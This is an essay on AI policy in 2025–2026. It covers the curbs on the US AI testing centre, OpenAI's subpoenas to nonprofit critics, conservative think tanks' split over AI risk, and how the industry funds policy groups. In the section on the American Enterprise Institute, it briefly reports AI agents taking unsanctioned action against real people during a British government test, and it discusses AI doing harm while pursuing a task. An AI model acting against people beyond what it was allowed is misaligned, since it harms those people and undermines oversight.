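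Hung thought the widening scope risked "diluting participants' attention" and leading to shallow engagement. The promises made in Delhi are some evidence for this, since they did not strengthen those made in Seoul. However, the wider agenda may have been necessary to get more signatures, and the early summits had left out harms that the Safety Conception includes. Government testers from several countries also continue the technical work elsewhere, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They published joint practices before the Delhi summit and met again in Seoul in July 2026. These meetings resemble the specialised talks that Hung wanted alongside the broad ones.

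### CAISI under White House control

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office above CAISI, has been acting director since.

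In June, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. That month the Commerce Department also restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found the results had little influence on the decision.

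The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 assessment and a joint test with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared in July. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale, which sells such tests, hopes to build more for the government. In November CAISI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much a model helps its user. The centre was still publishing methods, but not assessments of the leading American models.

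In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This time only the name changed. The order defines the new term as the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, and the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 version almost word for word.

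A change in who supervises the staff matters more. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. CAISI needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer, which also counts part of a government loan, puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. A House committee has advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and raise its funding.

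Companies still submit models to CAISI by choice, and no law requires them to act on its findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their newest models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But OpenAI has said its voluntary work with both institutes led to practical security improvements.

In September 2026, as company heads called for outside checks on their models, Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, told the Associated Press that they were not asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. He said they wanted to set the terms of their audits and choose the auditors (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Stosz now works for Transluce, a private evaluator that could gain work under such an arrangement, so his criticism runs against his employer's interest. OpenAI can point out that in June it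 publicly asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, but a company can support a better-equipped tester without wanting it to have the power to block a release.

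## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits and the quarrel over who pays critics

In August 2025, while California's legislators were still negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin at home with a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) from OpenAI. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. OpenAI asked for his private communications about the bill, although it had issued the subpoena in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought over OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. OpenAI suspected that Musk was also paying its critics.

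### The restructuring and the lawsuit

Musk helped launch OpenAI as a charity in 2015. OpenAI (2025) alleged in court that he pledged $1 billion and then demanded control, which the other founders refused. He left in 2018 and now has a rival company, xAI. He sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion to buy it. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment.

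OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In May 2025 it told California's attorney general that its nonprofit would control this corporation and own a large part of it, which would give the nonprofit more to spend (OpenAI, 2025). A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had already asked the attorney general to step in. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. AI safety groups worried more about control, since a board with a charitable duty could in principle hold back a profitable but dangerous model.

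OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. Microsoft received a 27% stake, and the nonprofit kept control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

### What OpenAI asked for

Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits have said they received subpoenas from OpenAI. The company also subpoenaed some of their leaders personally, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

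| Recipient | Part in the dispute | Reported demands that went beyond Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments; sponsored SB 53 | All funders; OpenAI's governance; SB 53 |
| The Midas Project | Helped to publish a critical report, *The OpenAI Files*; organised an open letter | All funders; OpenAI's governance and investors |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | All funders; OpenAI's governance; SB 1047; AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
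| Ekō | Ran a petition against the restructuring | All funders; OpenAI's governance |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked the attorney general to protect the charity's assets | Anything on OpenAI's structure and governance |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on large-scale AI risks | "Quite broad", with no details given |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Backed a state bill that could have hindered the restructuring | Its funding |

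In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi reproduces all nine requests to Encode from a copy that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, posted in the company's defence. Three concern only Musk and his associates, and cover any role he had in founding Encode, in funding it, or in the open letter. Two more cover coordination or contact with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Another covers Musk's bid for OpenAI and any others.

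The remaining three requests do not depend on a link to Musk. OpenAI asked Encode to identify every funder, with amounts and dates, and to hand over all documents about OpenAI's governance and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". The SB 53 request mentions Musk only as one example of what it includes. Read literally, it also covered Calvin's messages to legislators and to former OpenAI employees. SB 53 included whistleblower protections, so some of those employees could have had good reason to keep their names from the company.

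### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon said that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had been among the first outside groups to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, and Kwon thought it odd for a safety organisation to side with him. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon said the subpoena was a routine step, not an accusation, and that a recipient with no relevant documents could simply say so.

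Kwon also answered more specific complaints. He said the word "all" is standard in such requests, and lawyers on each side then negotiate over what the recipient will produce. According to Kwon, deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and the delivery firm had called Calvin in advance. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. The Midas Project had filed nothing in Musk's case, but Kwon said it was one of several groups, some "suddenly newly formed", whose campaigns backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

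Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued more broadly that critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who funds them, The Decoder reported. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that she also wrote the company's complaint to California's political ethics agency, in which OpenAI accused CANI of breaking lobbying law. CANI told Politico (2025) that Musk did not fund it and named the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig as one of its funders.

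Some of this defence is sound. OpenAI had accused Musk of harassment in its counterclaims, so it had a legitimate reason to look for evidence that he was financing campaigns against it. Lawyers often begin with broad requests. Kwon was also roughly right about the timing he found suspicious. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said in October 2025 that the group was 19 months old, so it began around the time of Musk's first lawsuit in early 2024. But the timing is weak evidence that Musk funded the group, and Johnston said he had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

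The explanation doesn't account for the requests about legislation. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later helped with a campaign against the restructuring, objected that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit. Encode had filed an *amicus* brief, in which an outsider advises the court, as had Delaware's attorney general. Page said that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing such briefs, and that Encode's brief included information about its funding. Kwon's complaint may still be accurate, since a funding statement in a brief need not list all of an organisation's donors.

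The San Francisco Foundation's experience makes it less plausible that OpenAI was only looking for Musk's money. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and said it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. The subpoena asked about Musk and Meta, and also requested everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure.

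### Objections from inside the company

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly to Calvin's account within hours. He wrote that it "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Achiam agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with public information and work constructively on bills like SB 53. He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

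Achiam compared the episode to an earlier one in which OpenAI had presented departing employees with agreements not to criticise it. The company had admitted that mistake and corrected it, but this time Kwon defended the subpoenas in two rounds of posts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such tactics. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, which he did not consider much better than a deliberate campaign.

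### What the courts decided

A magistrate judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it, but said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much the company sought. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that the judge had temporarily blocked further inquiries into the offer and any involvement by Meta. The order did not decide whether the nonprofits had to answer their subpoenas, but it weakened the requests about Meta and the bid.

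Encode sent a written objection and handed over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said in October that the period for collecting evidence had closed, so the dispute with Encode seems to have ended without a ruling.

Musk's own case failed in May 2026. A jury found unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

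### What the subpoenas cost

The subpoenas did documented harm to small organisations, though the sums involved were modest. Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project's only employee was Johnston, and it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. For an organisation that size, even the lower end of Calvin's estimate would have been a serious expense.

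James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it is expensive to search an organisation's records for such broad requests or to ask a court to cancel them. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Neither Calvin nor Johnston said how many hours of staff time the subpoenas took.

After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy insurance for legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. He also said, in an interview reported by Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, that OpenAI had also wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to. Sources may hesitate to talk to an organisation that could be forced to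 reveal them, even if it never does.

There is much less evidence that the subpoenas silenced anyone. Calvin kept quiet about his until Newsom had signed SB 53, but he said this was to keep attention on the bill. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general that May to reopen his agreement with OpenAI. In July it called in Fortune (2026) for fuller disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks before the company sold shares to the public. According to WIRED, Encode, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later signed a letter criticising xAI's safety record. Groups secretly directed by Musk would probably not have signed it.

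However, these are the groups that chose to speak. A small charity that dropped a campaign, or a former employee who stopped returning calls, would probably not announce it. Johnston thought he might have backed down if he had been a little less experienced. To find a deterrent effect, a researcher would have to ask organisations that never received a subpoena whether the news changed their plans.

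### The same complaint about journalists

NBC News reported on the subpoenas in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that the journalist was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The nonprofit launched in 2022 and pays early-career journalists to cover AI inside established newsrooms for several months. One of the center's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which had received a subpoena and appeared in the story. NBC then added a note about the connection.

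OpenAI had a point about the missing disclosure. Readers of a story about how a company treats its critics would want to know that one of those critics helps pay for the reporter's fellowship. But OpenAI complained about the funding, not the reporting, and its own executives had confirmed the subpoenas' existence and wording.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funds Tarbell. Tarbell publishes Transformer, the newsletter that has reported many of the details about AI companies' political money. The Verge, which published Field's account of the subpoenas, has hosted Tarbell fellows, as have Bloomberg, Time, The Information and the Los Angeles Times. Semafor briefly hosted a fellow but ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

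Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, described a "strict firewall" between the centre's funding and what fellows write. He said fellows and their newsrooms have full autonomy and Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. All of these sources have an interest in saying so, but the published work partly supports them. Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

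A firewall of this kind protects individual stories, but a funder can still influence how many reporters cover AI and choose a centre whose selection of fellows it trusts. This helps set the agenda, as paying for advisers in Congress does, and it can work even if no donor reads a draft. Tani advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view.

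OpenAI gives money to newsrooms too. In 2024 it started a fellowship programme with the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, and in July 2026 it renewed a $5 million commitment to local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). That September, OpenAI (2026) announced work with journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. These programmes mostly help journalists use AI rather than pay them to investigate it. But an editor whose newsroom depends on OpenAI's money still has a reason to hesitate over a damaging story about the company, so readers of the newsroom's coverage of OpenAI should know about the funding.

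### What critics and companies should disclose

O'Leary's demand to know who funds a group that wants to shape AI law is reasonable, and it also applies to OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, the company pledged that sum to a child safety coalition, some of whose members did not know about its backing. Some political groups on both sides of the AI debate also keep their donors' names private. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's grants were public enough for David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, to attack them in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

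A workable rule would require any group that campaigns on AI to name its large donors and any donor with a commercial stake in the outcome. Companies would have to name the groups they finance, and newsrooms would have to disclose a reporter's outside funder in any story that mentions that funder. Under this rule, Encode would have to reveal more than it has, OpenAI would have had to tell its coalition partners who was paying, and NBC would have had to add its note before publication.

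Such a rule would not justify the subpoenas. Anyone can read a published donor list, including legislators and reporters, whereas a subpoena gives the information to one company with a stake in the debate. OpenAI also asked for drafts, contacts and conversations, which reveal a critic's strategy and sources rather than its backers.

Donors to small groups have some claim to privacy, because people who fund critics of a powerful company may fear retaliation, so the threshold for disclosure matters. If the Midas Project had to name every donor who supplied at least a tenth of its income, it would expose people who gave less than $7,500. A fixed threshold of $50,000 would keep those donors anonymous and still reveal a billionaire who paid for most of a campaign.

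## Right-leaning think tanks and their disagreement over which AI risks matter

Think tanks depend on donors too, and several on the American right take money from AI companies, from foundations worried about catastrophe, or from both. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout 2026, so these organisations had unusually good access to the people writing federal AI policy, but they gave them conflicting advice.

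The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, from August 2026, describes three camps. The "Skeptics" come mostly from the religious and populist right. They worry about workers, children and local communities, and about a small elite gaining vast power. Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have voiced these concerns. The techno-optimists expect AI to cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and they fear that any hesitation would let China take the lead. They are the smallest camp, but they have money and, through people such as David Sacks, access to the White House. The third camp is generally pro-business and includes most elected Republicans. It usually sides with the optimists and makes minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for their power.

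The Skeptics mostly fear present-day harms and job loss, while the optimists fear losing a technological lead. Extinction is not the main worry of any of the three camps. The camps also split internally. For example, the Skeptics disagree among themselves about whether the government should own shares in AI companies, and so do the optimists.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses one of the broadest definitions of "AI safety", covering potential risks that AI development poses to human welfare, from lost jobs to extinction. But it thinks any of these fears could be exploited for regulatory capture.

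Its argument rests on a decades-old theory by the economist Bruce Yandle. When some American towns and states banned liquor sales on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competitors for a day. Yandle claimed that regulation is especially durable when one group makes a moral case for it and another makes money from it. The two groups need not cooperate.

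R Street applies the theory to AI in roughly these steps:

1. Safety advocates, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", warn lawmakers about AI. Lawmakers know little about the technology, so the warnings influence which problems they consider and which solutions they take seriously.
2. The leading AI companies face strong competition. R Street cites research in which the technical lead alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and estimates that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023.
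3. Companies that want relief from this competition support new rules. Lawmakers need their expertise, so the companies can influence details such as which developers a law covers.
4. Compliance costs fall hardest on smaller firms and on firms that have not yet entered the market. The established companies can then charge more or gain customers.
5. The rules have a moral purpose, so the companies attract little public criticism for supporting them.

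Yandle makes the same case himself in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. His main evidence is that Sam Altman, testifying to a Senate committee in May 2023, proposed an agency to license AI systems. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation as well. Yandle accepts that Altman may have been sincere, but argues that a sheltered market would let OpenAI help set the standards for everyone else.

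To confirm the theory for a particular law, a researcher would need to show that leading companies supported the law, that they influenced the terms that burden their rivals, and that fewer rivals then entered or survived. R Street documents a motive in detail but names no law that meets these conditions.

The evidence from the fights over AI law is mixed. Altman's licensing proposal fits the theory, but Anthropic opposed licensing and Congress never adopted it. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047, which it should have welcomed if the theory were right. OpenAI's and Anthropic's later support for state laws fits better, but those laws have a revenue threshold that exempts most start-ups from the main duties. A defender of the theory could answer that established companies most fear fast-growing rivals, which will soon pass that threshold. Nobody can yet check whether the laws reduce competition,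 because the strictest requirement, the Illinois audit, doesn't begin until 2028.

A law that met all three conditions might still not be capture in Wei and colleagues' sense, because preventing a disaster could be worth some loss of competition.

### The same theory applied to opponents of regulation

Companies can also profit when there are no rules, and sincere believers in free markets can make the moral case for having none. The theory therefore predicts industry-funded opposition to regulation as readily as support for it, and there is plenty of such opposition. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, a new offshoot of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future, would run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation.

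Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, previously led the Digital First Project, which advocates "market-friendly policies". Transformer reported in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* that Digital First has no legal existence of its own. Leamer said it was a project of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) with undisclosed donors. More than 75% of American Resolve's spending in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory, the Republican consultancy that had set it up and where Leamer had been a vice president. None of this shows that Leamer is insincere. Yandle's theory applies whether or not he is sincere, but the public cannot find out who the bootleggers are in this case.

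Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The total includes money from Anthropic, which has supported state safety laws, so it is not a measure of the industry's opposition to regulation.

Companies can use safety work as an argument against oversight. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine privacy tools, methods for limiting bias, model evaluations and alignment techniques. Companies present these as answers to public concerns, but Yew and Judge argue that companies also use them to influence the law. On this account, a company can supply the moral argument, which is the Baptist's role, as well as benefit from the result, which is the bootlegger's.

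R Street could accept most of this, because it wants to reduce the power companies get from any kind of regulation. Its alternative is "private ordering", in which developers, users, insurers and competing private bodies set the rules. A certifier that approved unsafe models would lose its reputation and then its customers. R Street cites insurers that have begun to cover AI risks and voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI, and offers credit-rating agencies as a precedent.

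Credit-rating agencies are an awkward choice because they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. The Partnership on AI also appears in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which lists the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy team. A larger problem is that the victims of an AI disaster may never have been customers of the developer or the certifier, so they could not punish a lenient certifier by taking their business elsewhere.

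Private auditing can also work alongside the law. The Dispatch describes SB 813, a 2025 California bill under which private organisations would have audited AI companies. Illinois also relies on private auditors but makes their audits compulsory. In these examples a legislature creates the demand for private governance, whereas R Street worries that public rules will crowd it out.

### Techno-panic and the case for waiting

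Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, has long favoured what he calls "permissionless innovation". According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that narrow laws should deal with specific abuses. In May 2024 he co-wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology. The primer uses "technopanic" to mean fear appeals and exaggerated threats that push the public and policymakers towards extreme measures. It accepts that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics make levelheaded arguments.

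Others on the free-market side concede less. According to Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026), Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, concludes that "We should do nothing about AI." He wants governments to observe the effects of AI, collect data and respond to problems that actually appear.

Waiting for evidence before regulating is sensible for harms that build up slowly and that a later law can reverse. If AI raises electricity bills near data centres, for instance, a state can measure the increase and change its tariffs. The case for waiting is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because the first clear evidence would be the disaster. Anyone who recommends waiting in both cases is assuming that the risk of catastrophe is very small, which is what the two sides disagree about.

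Writers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) do argue for that assumption. In *The Essential Reason AI Will Not Kill Us*, Harper (2026) contends that an AI loose in the world would have no reason or impulse to harm people. But an AI with no hostile motive can still help a person who intends harm. It can also do damage while pursuing a task, which is what people who fear a loss of control usually expect. AI agents did this on a small scale when they took unsanctioned action against real people during a British government test.

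In *AI anxiety*, an issue of his newsletter Faster, Please!, AEI's James Pethokoukis calls generative AI powerful but gives reasons why it won't transform the economy overnight. At the time, fewer than one in five US business establishments used AI. Large organisations take years to reorganise around a new tool, people who get richer often choose to work less, and slow sectors such as health care hold back the wider economy. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, from July 2026, he wrote that superintelligence could happen "sooner rather than later". He rejected a scenario called AI 2040 mainly because it showed the economy growing by 100% a year for several years while employment fell to 12%.

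These are good reasons to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. They are less relevant to catastrophic risk, because someone planning a cyberattack can use AI without waiting for hospitals and insurers to reorganise their work.

AEI has no single view either. In AEI's *DOGE and the Doomers*, Yuval Levin responds to the idea that AI might kill everyone within a few years with "Count me dubious, but who knows?" The institute has also set up a Council on AI Ethics made up mostly of social conservatives, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The AI Future* sets predictions of doom beside equally confident predictions of abundance from people such as Elon Musk. The free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University regularly opposes government intervention in markets, including in technology, according to Tech Transparency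 Project's *Working the Refs*.

### Social conservatives and the safety nonprofits

Social conservatives organised on AI because of the moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank critical of free-market economics, describes the campaign in *Fighting for a Better Future*. A few dozen people at most were then working on conservative AI policy, and many of them joined a Signal group chat to fight the moratorium. After the Senate rejected it, they met in September 2025 and settled on the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state AI laws only if it also passed strong federal protections for families, workers and communities.

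The group grew into the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched in March 2026. Its policy council includes representatives of the Heritage Foundation, one of the largest conservative think tanks, and of the Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and children's well-being. Axios reported in *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) that the alliance planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in its first year. Axios did not name any of the alliance's donors.

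Littlejohn lists three themes for the alliance's work. The first is families, including children's relationships with chatbots and the use of AI in classrooms. The second is work, where the alliance objects that companies ask workers and creators to train their own replacements. The third is self-government, which covers both foreign adversaries and American billionaires whose AI endangers national security. Mitchell (2026) reported that in a poll commissioned by the alliance, 83% of voters were concerned about the development of AI and 81% supported government guardrails. The question was too general to show which guardrails people want.

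Safety nonprofits had been looking for allies like these. For about a decade, their donors had mostly tried to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among potential concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. A commenter on *Excerpts on AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about speeches at a conservative conference, urged effective altruists to approach conservatives in language that appeals to them.

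In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and progressive organisers, and none knew in advance who else was coming, according to an article that the Institute for Family Studies republished as *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Future of Life Institute released the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. Attack of the Fanboy, an entertainment news site, listed the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America among the signatories.

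The declaration has sections on keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty and holding AI companies responsible, according to i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The draft preamble in Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and warns of harm to childhood, family, faith and community. Someone who fears extinction can support the declaration because it seeks controllable AI, and a social conservative can support it because it seeks to protect family and faith. Both worry about concentrated power because a company that nobody can restrain might release a dangerous model or a chatbot that exploits lonely teenagers.

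The think tanks may still rank the risks differently, and a deal in Congress would force them to choose which to prioritize. Federal rules that covered only catastrophic risk might satisfy a group that mainly fears extinction, but they would not meet the demand for "no preemption without protection" if families and workers lost their state safeguards.

Money has also passed between the two groups. The Future of Life Institute awarded the Institute for Family Studies $550,000 for a project on "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" (Future of Life Institute, *Institute for Family Studies*, 2026). The funder lists the award among its *2025 Grants*, so it came before the New Orleans meeting or very shortly before the invitations went out. In July 2026 Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to win support among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public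 First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, written from the right, alleges that effective altruists built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate conservative politics. Safety donors have paid for some of the work, and the Future of Life Institute convened the meeting. But "fake" is a poor description of the Alliance for a Better Future. Its launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, traces the group to earlier fights over children's safety online, and its member organisations have their own supporters. The grant probably expanded the Institute for Family Studies' work on AI, but there is no sign that it gave the organisation its concern for children.

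### National strength, with and without restraint

Techno-optimists usually cite China as a reason to avoid rules, but Tim Estes, chairman of the Alliance for a Better Future, uses the same rivalry to argue for them. He said in the launch announcement that America can win only if its AI is trustworthy. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's conservative-leaning Hoover Institution, instead describes two "barely controlled" races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks only money and physical limits restrain either race, and he sees little sign of an arms control agreement. His view shows that a conservative can put national security first and still worry about American companies.

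The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) works across these divisions. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 and is now based near the Capitol. It tries to bring technologists and policymakers together to promote American prosperity and security. The American Conservative calls it one of Washington's most influential AI policy organisations, partly because it can address the concerns of all three camps, although its own outlook is optimistic.

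The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) generally takes no position as an institution, and its staff may disagree in public, according to its *About* page. One of its economists praised the FRONTIER Act, and it has hosted Horizon fellows. A senior fellow has served on the board of Alliance for the Future, which formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. This openness gives FAI contacts in every camp. Because FAI seldom takes an institutional position, it is also hard to tell whether donors influence its positions.

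FAI's supporters are just as varied. They include the conservative Bradley and Scaife foundations, the liberal Hewlett and Packard foundations, and Coefficient Giving. FAI's corporate supporters and event sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Some of these companies took opposite sides over the Illinois safety act.

*AI Claims Political Neutrality*, Lucas's (2026) article for the conservative Daily Signal, drew attention to the Foundation for American Innovation's money from the left, listing $1.7 million from Packard, $976,000 from Coefficient Giving and $350,000 from Hewlett. It also reported that Bradley and Scaife had each given more than $300,000 a year. The purposes of these grants matter more than the donors' politics. Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* shows that its $1.7 million went to a project on reforming the federal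 government, and Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* describes work on strengthening Congress. Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's predecessor, did fund work on AI. Its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* records $423,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety".

FAI's president, Zach Graves, told Lucas that no funder provides more than 10% of its revenue, and that its work helps funders shape their thinking about AI, "not the other way around". The 10% limit makes FAI less vulnerable to any one donor, but it protects less against an interest that several donors share. FAI doesn't say on its page how much the technology companies give in total.

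### OpenAI's and Google's grants

On 17 August 2026 OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects in the United States, Europe, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to its call for proposals. The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, according to *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The cash averages about $71,000 per project, less than Horizon pays one fellow for a year.

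Three of the American recipients lean right. AEI and the Urban Institute, a liberal think tank, will run a commission to develop scenarios for low, moderate and high disruption of the workforce. It will identify signs that show which scenario is under way and match them to policies. The Tax Foundation will study how AI could change the shares of government revenue that come from wages, profits and capital gains. The Abundance Institute will compare ways for states to generate and transmit more power for data centres.

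OpenAI also funded the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and two projects on catastrophic risk, one about AI systems that improve themselves without control and one about biology. The list as a whole does not favour the right (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*), but the three right-leaning American groups all received money for economic subjects. The call followed from an OpenAI policy document of April 2026, and the company says it wants others to test, challenge and build on the document's ideas. Recipients may reach any conclusion, but they may still spend six months on a question that OpenAI chose, which is a mild form of agenda-setting.

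Google has funded think tanks for longer and on a larger scale. In September 2023 it announced a $20 million fund for research on AI, whose first recipients included R Street, Brookings and a civil rights group's education fund (Gosselink, 2023, *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*). In April 2026 it announced another $15 million for recipients including American Compass, Littlejohn's employer (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*).

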